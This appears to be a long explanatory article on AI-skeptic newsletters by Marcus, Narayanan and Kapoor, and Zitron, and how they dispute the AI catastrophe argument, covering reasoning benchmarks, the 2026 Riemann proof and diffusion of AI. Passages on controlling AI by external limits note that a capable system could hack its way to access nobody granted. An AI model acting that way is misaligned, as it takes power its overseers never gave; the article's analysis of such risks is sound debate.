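# AI-skeptic newsletters and their case against AI risk arguments

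## The newsletters and the risk argument they answer

A skeptic newsletter is a newsletter, blog or podcast whose writers regularly argue that artificial intelligence is overhyped, that talk of AI catastrophe is mistaken, or both. The best known are Gary Marcus's *Marcus on AI*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (*AI Snake Oil* until 2025) and Ed Zitron's *Where's Your Ed At*. Their writers argue with AI companies that promise machines as capable as people, and with safety writers, who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that the risk calls for action now.

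The dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made LLMs famous. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

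Many of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Writers differ on the exact test. The writer Matthew Butterick complains that AGI has no clear meaning as a goal, unlike landing astronauts on Mars. In *Domination*, he quotes Marcus's definition, which requires human-level reliability as well as flexibility. A system that beat experts at most tasks but failed unpredictably at easy ones would therefore fail Marcus's test, though it would pass some other people's.

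Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors in control would be catastrophic but not existential. Much of the disagreement between skeptics and safety writers is about the difference between these two kinds of risk.

### The writers

Marcus is a cognitive scientist. Project Syndicate's *Gary Marcus* page lists him as emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and founder of two companies, Robust.AI and Geometric.AI. He began the newsletter in May 2022 with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, a reply to a Twitter thread in which Nando de Freitas, an executive at the AI laboratory DeepMind, had declared that AI was now all about scale and that "the game is over". Marcus replied that parameter counts had already gone from millions to trillions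 and the models still made errors no child would make. The image generator DALL-E 2, for example, could paint an astronaut on a horse but struggled to paint a red cube on top of a blue one. The newsletter was called *The Road to AI We Can Trust* in late 2023, according to entries in Rubin's *AI Reading List*, and is now called *Marcus on AI*.

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, who earlier worked at Facebook, is a doctoral candidate there. Their project grew out of lecture slides that Narayanan put online in November 2019, which people downloaded tens of thousands of times. In *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, a post on AI as Normal Technology, the two recall that many people already suspected much of the AI around them was fake, and that a computer science professor had given that suspicion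 legitimacy. They started the newsletter in 2022 and published a book in September 2024, both called *AI Snake Oil*. At that time they criticized products already in use. One early post discussed a tool that Toronto had used, with bad results, to predict when a public beach would be safe.

In April 2025 they published a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology", on how AI will change society over the coming decades. It became the most influential thing either had written, and that September they renamed the newsletter after it.

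Zitron is a former games journalist and does not come from science or policy. He runs a public relations firm, EZPR, and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*. According to the Wikipedia article *Ed Zitron*, he founded the firm in 2013 and started the newsletter in 2020, before the AI boom. In *Software Has Eaten The Media*, Zitron argues that markets reward endless revenue growth whether or not a company makes a good product, an idea he calls the Rot Economy. His complaint about AI extends this older one. His AI posts are mostly about finance, with titles such as "The AI Data Center Financial Crisis". In an early 2026 WIRED profile, *THE MANY SIDES OF Ed Zitron*, Craggs (2026) noted that Zitron, one of the loudest critics of AI, also does publicity for AI companies.

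Other writers have different concerns from these three. Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender focus on ethics and treat AI as the latest technology through which powerful companies can harm people with less power. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about the Luddites, and Amy Castor and David Gerard of *Pivot to AI* focus on labor, attacking the industry's business model and what automation does to workers. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has written *AI Panic*, a newsletter on AI "hype and panic", since September 2023, according to Weiss-Blatt's *about me* page.

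### The risk argument in four steps

Safety writers disagree about a great deal, but the argument that most of them share has four steps:

1. AI will soon outperform people broadly.
2. Such systems may pursue aims nobody intended, and may be hard to stop.
3. This could kill or disempower humanity.
4. So governments and companies should take special measures now.

The risk argument's opening claim usually combines several beliefs. A blogger at The Deep Dish, who has grown less worried about AI doom, lists three: AGI is plausibly months or years away, nothing makes the human brain the upper limit of intelligence, and a human-level AGI could quickly improve itself into a superintelligence, a mind as far above people as people are above insects. This last process is called recursive self-improvement.

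The worry about unintended aims concerns the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system the aims its makers intended. Some people who build these systems share the worry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (TechSpot, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, publicly agreed within hours. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

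The best-known version of the risk argument's conclusion is a sentence that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and many researchers signed in 2023. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023).

Each claim builds on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 50% chance of soon outperforming people, such AI then has a 50% chance of escaping control, and an escape has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of disaster by this route is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight, which is not far from Hubinger's figure. A skeptic therefore gains little by showing that one of the claims is somewhat more likely false than true. The skeptic has to show that a claim is almost certainly false, or that the proposed measures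 would be useless or harmful even if the danger is real.

The three newsletters break the chain in different places.

| Step | Marcus | Narayanan and Kapoor | Zitron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI soon outperforms people broadly | Denies "soon"; accepts that AGI will come | Deny superintelligence; accept that abilities may keep rising fast | Denies |
| 2. Unintended aims, hard to stop | Denies that machines want to take over, now or soon; accepts that today's systems are hard to control | Deny that control is especially hard | Not part of his main case |
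| 3. Could kill or disempower humanity | Denies extinction; accepts catastrophe | Deny that AI itself is an existential risk; accept serious harm from misuse | Not part of his main case |
| 4. Special measures now | Accepts | Deny "extraordinary" measures; accept ordinary regulation and preparation | Not part of his main case |

In his column, Marcus agrees with safety writers more than his reputation would suggest. After the journalist Casey Newton wrote that skeptics think superintelligence may never arrive, Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (December 2024) that he always says AGI will come, "just not soon". His reason is that scaling LLMs will not get there. At the World Science Festival in 2026, he said that most recent progress had come from conventional code added around the models, such as loops and Python interpreters.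 He may be right about the cause, but it hardly matters to the risk argument, because if LLMs plus conventional code improve quickly, people face the resulting system just as soon.

He also doesn't rest his case on his own forecast. In the same reply to Newton, he wrote that even a 5% chance of being wrong about diminishing returns would be reason to prepare immediately, and he called for a global treaty. Safety writers reason the same way, but from a higher probability. He does not, however, accept their argument about extinction. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. His position had barely changed three years later. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) allowed that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but said he had never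 seen anyone explain with any sophistication how that would lead to every human dying.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject more of the argument, and on different grounds. They call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", yet they do not expect AI to stall. When interest in their essay jumped in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the new readers might have misunderstood it. They claim that AI's effects will come gradually even if its abilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about that.

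On safety, they say that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, by using limits outside the system, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Almost all of their disagreement with safety writers depends on this claim, because if external limits hold, a system's goals matter much less. In a footnote to the same post, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

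They do worry about people using AI to cause harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology, so their argument about slow effects does not apply to attackers. Their remedy is resilience, society's ability to limit and recover from harm, whoever builds or misuses AI. They prefer this to restricting which models a company may release.

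Zitron's objection comes before any of this. *Episode 72*, a critical post on the blog Things I Know Nothing About, quotes him as saying that "AI is a marketing term and it doesn't mean anything". In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron (2025) objects to the financial waste, the environmental destruction and the pressure to admire an industry in which, he says, almost nobody but the chipmaker NVIDIA and some consultants makes money. If he is right and the money runs out, companies would have less to spend on computing power, and very capable AI would probably arrive later. His argument doesn't address whether that AI would be safe.

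Weiss-Blatt criticizes the safety writers themselves as much as their premises. According to her Techdirt profile, she reviewed a documentary in April 2026 that featured both worried and unworried experts, and called this "false balance" because she thinks the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side.

### Overhyped and dangerous at once

People use the term "AI skepticism" for two separate claims, that AI is overhyped and that AI is not dangerous, and a person can hold either without the other. The *AI skepticism* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as doubt about arguments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. Elsewhere, people use it to mean doubt about what the technology can do.

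Marcus has distinguished AI risk from AGI risk since March 2023, when he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his near-term worry was "Mediocre AI", unreliable software that is very widely used and has access to the outside world. He thought power mattered more than intelligence and often came down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. His example was the startup Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any piece of software, despite their tendency to make things up.

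By September 2026, when LLMs had wide access to the internet, Marcus had gone beyond warnings. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a public boycott and for companies to stop building, or at least deploying, untrustworthy AI until they can make it reliable. He described his "p(doom)", the estimated chance that AI ends humanity, as low, but his "p(dystopia)" as high. A month later, he warned on television that AI will cost lives and that letting companies police themselves is not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reported for Fox Business in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

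Marcus insists that the trouble with current machines is unreliability, not excessive intelligence. That fits the danger of a model inventing a fact in a military targeting system. It fits less well with other dangers on his list, such as AI-generated pathogens and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure, because a system has to be rather good at biology or hacking to help with those. Some of what he fears is people misusing capable models, and that danger will grow as the models improve.

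The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026), he denies that superintelligence is coming but still wants outside intervention in the AI laboratories, because he thinks their pursuit of it leads them into reckless experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI to have profound effects but see no need for emergency measures. They compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their 2025 essay. They also say that their economic and safety cases rest on different arguments, so a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, accepted their account of slow change in the labor market but rejected their calm about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

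### Riley's objection to a single camp

Newton's essay had divided commentators into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and bad. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and calls himself a skeptic, objected within days. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, offered nine groupings instead:

- cognitive scientists who doubt that LLMs can reason or form abstractions as people do, such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet
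- neuroscientists and linguists who study how LLMs differ from human language users
- critics of AI art and literature, such as the author Ted Chiang
- critics of AI in education
- the scholars around DAIR, including Gebru and Bender
- "neo-Luddite" commentators, among them Zitron, Merchant, Castor and Gerard
- skeptics of AI doom, or "the Princeton school", with Narayanan and Kapoor at the center
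- technical writers who probe how the models work and where they fail
- Marcus, who gets a wing to himself because he would fit in several of the others

For each of the first eight groups, Riley asked whether its members believe that AI is fake or that it "sucks". He answered no for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. By Riley's account, Newton had mistaken one part of the movement for the whole, and when Riley pressed him for the names of skeptics other than Marcus, Newton could offer only Zitron and *Pivot to AI*.

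Riley is not a neutral judge, since he is a friend of Marcus, and he describes his list as personal and incomplete. But the programmer Simon Willison, whom Riley had placed among the technical writers, wrote in *11th December 2024* (Willison, 2024) that the description fitted. A bigger limitation for anyone interested in catastrophe is that Riley sorts people mainly by profession and subject. Only the Princeton school is defined by its view of AI doom. Readers can infer little from membership in the other groups about which part of the risk argument, if any, a person would dispute.

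Even Narayanan and Kapoor, the leading members of the Princeton school, reject the name "AI skeptics". Nine months after Riley's essay, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology, "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics", and added that their view could seem skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

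## The argument that language models cannot reason or generalize

Marcus expects AGI to take a long time because he thinks LLMs have inherited a flaw he first described in 1998, when neural networks were tiny. He wrote in a June 2025 post, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, that networks can generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. Researchers call good performance on cases unlike the training data out-of-distribution generalization. If LLMs lack it, the opening claim of the risk argument is doubtful, because new situations keep arising that no training set contains.

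According to this argument, a network learns by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the examples, so it picks up patterns that hold near those examples. Reasoning, however, requires rules that hold for any value. Someone who understands that x + 0 = x can apply the rule to x = 7,318 without having seen that case. More data and bigger networks widen the range of familiar cases but don't remove its limits, so on this view scaling alone will always leave some errors. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic.

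### Copying binary numbers

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus used a simple copying task to illustrate the problem. A small network receives a binary number, one digit per input unit, and has to output the same number. The training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary: 0010 → 0010, 0100 → 0100, 1010 → 1010. The network soon copies even numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training examples, but it outputs 1110 when given the odd number 1111.

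The training procedure explains the mistake. After each error, it changes every connection by

Δw = η · δ · x

where η is a fixed step size, δ is the error signal at the receiving unit and x is the activity coming in. The last digit was 0 in every example, so x was 0 and Δw was 0 on every connection leading from that digit. Those connections never learned anything. The output unit for the last digit, meanwhile, had only ever needed to produce 0, and it learned to do so whatever came in.

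If a network is trained only on examples of copying four-digit numbers that end in 0, the rules "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the examples equally well. People assume the first rule. Marcus concluded that people can represent a variable, a placeholder that takes any value, and that networks of this kind cannot. In 1999 he reported in *Science* that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

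The example is sound, but it is about one kind of network. LLMs use a different design, the transformer, which applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying one digit can carry over to another. Even the small network stops failing if some odd numbers are added to its training data. For LLMs, the question is whether training on much of the world's text still leaves important gaps. Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander were already disputing this in 2022. Answering it requires tests on LLMs themselves, and researchers at Apple provided two that skeptics relied on heavily.

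### Apple's word problems

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and by 2024 the best models answered about 95% of them correctly. They might have understood the arithmetic, or their training data might have included the same questions or similar ones. To find out, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 questions in all, and tested 25 models on them. A model that understands a problem should do equally well on every version.

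Many of the smaller models scored inconsistently on different versions of the same questions. Gemma2-9B's scores varied by more than 12 percentage points from one set of versions to another. GPT-4o, however, scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% on the new ones. The team acknowledges that the differences between scores on the old and new questions are not significant under a statistical test that its critics prefer.

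A second experiment had much larger effects. The researchers added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Changed names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause | Fall in points |
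|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

The team first showed some models eight worked solutions to the same question without the distracting clause, but this made little difference. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus wrote that nobody could build reliable agents on a foundation where a few irrelevant words change the answer. He noted that two Stanford researchers had found the same weakness in 2017.

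The choice of statistical test can't explain drops this large. But some of the questions are unfair. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a human reader might well think the donation matters. The results also fit badly with the idea that the flaw is permanent. The weakest models lost around 60 points, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model (an LLM trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering), lost 15.

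### The Tower of Hanoi

Eight months later, an overlapping Apple team tested reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

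Marcus said the paper was "pretty devastating" for LLMs. He focused on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. He wrote that a patient seven-year-old can learn it and that Herbert Simon had solved it with AI in 1957. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it in less than 80% of its attempts with seven disks and almost never with eight. Marcus inferred from this that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

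Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves the puzzle takes. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that this length explained the collapse. The comment is slight, since Claude Opus wrote most of it and Lawsen ran too few trials for proper statistics, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A model needs about ten tokens (word fragments) to write down one move, and Apple's limit was 64,000 tokens. Occasional errors on single moves could also explain the collapse. The last column below gives the chance of a flawless solution if a model gets each move right 99.8% of the time, which would roughly match Claude's score with seven disks.

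| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no error at 99.8% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

Output limits make the Tower of Hanoi impossible with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases when they revised their paper. But output limits don't explain Claude's failure with eight disks, which need only 2,550 tokens. A small, constant error rate doesn't explain it either, because Claude would still have solved about 60% of the eight-disk puzzles, and it solved almost none.

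Lawsen answered that models choose to stop early. Another user had seen one explain that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This surely happened in some runs. In the Apple data, however, models typically made their first wrong move about 40 moves into the eight-disk puzzle, which is different from deciding to stop. The Apple team also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and the collapse came at about the same point.

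The best evidence on this comes from a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025). It asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of long answers. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule.

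Lawsen was right, however, about River Crossing, another of the puzzles. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The Apple team had included these unsolvable versions and marked every model wrong on them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, which can be solved in very few ways. The Apple team replied that the models it tested had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

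In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus collected the main objections to the paper and judged them all inadequate. Simon Willison was grateful for the collection but not persuaded by Marcus's verdict. He thought the Apple paper was a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose LLMs' weaknesses, and that it had received far more attention than it deserved.

Despite the rebuttals, the failure at eight disks still shows that reasoning models in mid-2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure by hand. Marcus conceded that many people can't either, but replied that this is why people invented computers, and that AGI should combine human flexibility with a machine's reliability.

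That reply raises the question of how well the model does when it has a computer too. Lawsen asked four models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. The Apple team objected that such programs are all over the web and that using a tool doesn't prove understanding. The objection is fair for Hanoi, but a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks is a rule with a variable in it, which the binary-number network could not form. Finding out whether LLMs can write such rules only when somebody has written them before requires testing them on open problems rather than puzzles with published solutions.

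### Problems nobody had solved

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer who called LLMs "decent solvers of already solved problems", a description that was no longer true sixteen months later.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) counted 722 articles and cited OpenAI's figure of three hours of model work for the average result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the number of papers at 372. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood their "clever new ideas" could do all sorts of new things with them.

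On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that four machine checks at the University of Waterloo, one of them with an independently written checker, found no errors.

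Progress had been quick. In June, the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the First Proof test, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautioned against reading too much into it. He pointed out that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and that nobody had yet learned a new technique from the proof, which was about 250,000 pages long. He also noted that the proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that took people years to write. He compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but had few other uses.

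The complaint about length was out of date within four days, because by November 26 Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. The point about human guidance is stronger, and it makes the Riemann proof poor evidence of what Claude can do alone. OpenAI's October results, which took three hours each, probably needed less guidance, although OpenAI has revealed too little for anyone to be sure. The Deep Blue comparison seems weakest where it concerns the machine. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude to write software, and Rubinstein used its coding version to run the checks on the proof.

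None of this fits the claim that LLMs can only handle problems close to ones they have seen, unless "close" includes a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over 160 years. A defender of Marcus could say that every step resembled something in the training data and only the combination was new. That may be true, but human proofs are like that too. A theory of generalization that counts every success as familiar after the fact also can't predict which problems LLMs will solve.

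### Outside mathematics

Marcus's better argument is that Lean works because mathematics allows formal verification, which is hard to achieve elsewhere. He said he had predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

Much of what makes LLMs unreliable is that their errors pile up, and a checker stops this. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Without a checker, its chance of a flawless proof is 0.5 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If a checker rejects every bad step and the model tries again, it needs about two attempts per step, or about 2,000 in all. Real proofs are messier, because a step can be valid and still lead nowhere, and a checker like Lean does not detect that.

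Software is partly checkable, because a program can run and pass or fail its tests. By late 2026, AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI safety writer, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing the situation to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but may be enriched further.

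Much other work, such as negotiating a contract, has no test that immediately shows whether a model did it well. Marcus maintains that AI is still not trustworthy enough for many applications.

If LLMs are weaker at open-ended work, that would fit Marcus's view that they struggle with problems unlike those in their training data. It would fit equally well with the fact that developers train them mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Marcus's theory implies that the gap will persist, but if the cause is what developers train on, the gap should narrow as they find ways to grade open-ended work.

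### Claude Code and the neurosymbolic claim

Marcus believes that developments in 2026 support his theory. That spring, a leak exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which an LLM works inside a conventional program that lets it edit files and run commands. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus described a 3,167-line file at its center, much of it if-then rules with 486 branch points, as "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, and that scaling had nothing to do with it. On X in May, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code and declared "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". A year earlier, Marcus (2025) had argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the leading companies were quietly moving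 toward his approach.

Critics think Marcus has unfairly shifted his position, from saying that LLMs are the wrong approach to saying that an LLM that calls a code interpreter is enough to count as neurosymbolic AI. This criticism is only partly fair, because in a 2018 paper he had already described deep learning as one tool among many and said that nobody needed to abandon it. He also deserves credit because some prominent researchers dismissed hybrid systems for years, and the leading systems of 2026 are hybrids.

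In June 2025, Marcus said that LLMs could at best write Python code, "supplementing their own weaknesses with outside symbolic code", and that even this was unreliable. Less than a year later, he described the same combination as the biggest advance since the LLM.

The definition is also too broad. If any network that works alongside if-then rules is neurosymbolic, then almost every AI product has been neurosymbolic. One of Marcus's readers, commenting on the Claude Code post, recalled that OpenAI had used simple text matching to screen GPT-3's output years earlier. The reader meant this as support, but if systems contained symbolic code all along, the label is nearly useless for explaining why they got so much better in 2026.

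Marcus originally argued that networks cannot form general rules and that symbols must supply them, so it matters which part of a hybrid system does the reasoning. In the Riemann case, the ideas came from Claude and Alpöge. Lean only accepts or rejects what it receives. In a coding agent, too, the LLM decides what program to write, and the conventional code around it runs the commands and enforces limits. Marcus was right that successful systems would combine networks with symbolic tools, but the mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against his reason for it.

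Some experiments do show symbolic methods solving reasoning tasks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. It solved 13% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with a leading neural system, it scored 32% in a related contest, which they present as better than either alone. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, described a hybrid that handled planning tasks with nearly a hundredth of the energy an LLM used. He acknowledged that its makers had built it only for those tasks, and that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea". Both results are good evidence that symbolic methods can save money and energy on narrow tasks, but not that LLMs cannot do those tasks.

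A researcher could find out what drove the advances of 2026 by varying the model and the tools separately. Lean and mathlib were already available in June, when the best model was still failing three or four First Proof problems out of ten, which suggests that much of the later improvement came from better models. But outsiders cannot run the experiment properly because the companies do not publish enough about their systems. Marcus (2026) made this complaint in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the day after the October release. OpenAI had not given a failure rate, described the architecture, or explained whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. Marcus wrote that nobody could tell from OpenAI's report whether the system was "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean with no generality.

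## The argument that institutions set the pace of AI's effects

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will keep improving, perhaps quickly, so their argument does not depend on Marcus being right about LLMs. They argue that the rest of society will take decades to absorb AI. If so, the opening claim of the risk argument could come true in a laboratory and people would still have years to react.

They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is confusing, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world as earlier general-purpose technologies did, in separate steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and only then do organizations and laws adapt. The later steps make up diffusion, the spread of a technology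 through organizations and daily life. Narayanan gave a software example of each step in his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference. He and his coauthor have named different limits on the speed of each step.

| Step | Narayanan's example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | LLMs | Computing power, cost, data that researchers can gather only in the real world, crowding around popular ideas |
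| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable models, and unusual cases that turn up only in real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | "Extreme personalization" | Laws, professional rules, and changes that many organizations have to make together |

Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. The paper also argues that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. That gives society many chances to intervene. A hospital can decline to buy a product, a regulator can demand a trial, and a court can make the seller pay for its mistakes.

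Put this way, the thesis is almost true by definition, as its authors admit. Hardly anyone believes that a model can change the world without being used. The dispute is about how long the chain from model to effects takes, and here the authors rely mainly on history. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged less than 3%.

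These cases are few, and in all of them people did the adapting. The EA Forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* argues that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is hard to see where they would move next if machines did that work too. AI might also speed up diffusion itself by writing the training manuals, connecting the old databases and redesigning the workflow. Narayanan gave a partial answer in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, saying that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to learn inside real organizations doing real tasks. The researcher Ajeya Cotra asked him what would happen if models got better at carrying skills over from areas where data is plentiful. If they did, companies would need less of that slow learning on the job, and the limit on products would loosen.

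### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, and so think people can stay in control however capable the models become. Their *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to modify the environment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described "powerful AI" as a system that can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, order materials and direct experiments. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but to order materials a system also needs an account and a budget, which people can refuse to provide.

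The two contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project. The first atomic bomb clearly worked, and it transformed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to be slower. Suppose a company announces a system that outperforms people at most paid work. Whether it outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether anyone lets it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can verify the claim. Defining AGI by test scores also fails, because developers can train a system to do well on the tests without making it useful. They conclude that businesses and governments should not change their plans because a company says it has built AGI.

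Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish capability from power, but they underestimate how hard the two are to keep apart. A system that is good enough at hacking can obtain access that nobody gave it, and people readily hand over access when it saves them money. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy badly supervised AI, as with self-driving cars, and want regulation where those reasons are too weak. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and their definition of power doesn't guarantee that it will come true.

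### Lawyers with better software

A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, applied the steps from invention to diffusion to the legal profession: a new LLM is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. The invention came early, since GPT-4 passed the bar exam. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (February 2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that however good the models get, clients will not get the legal outcomes they want for less money unless the profession changes.

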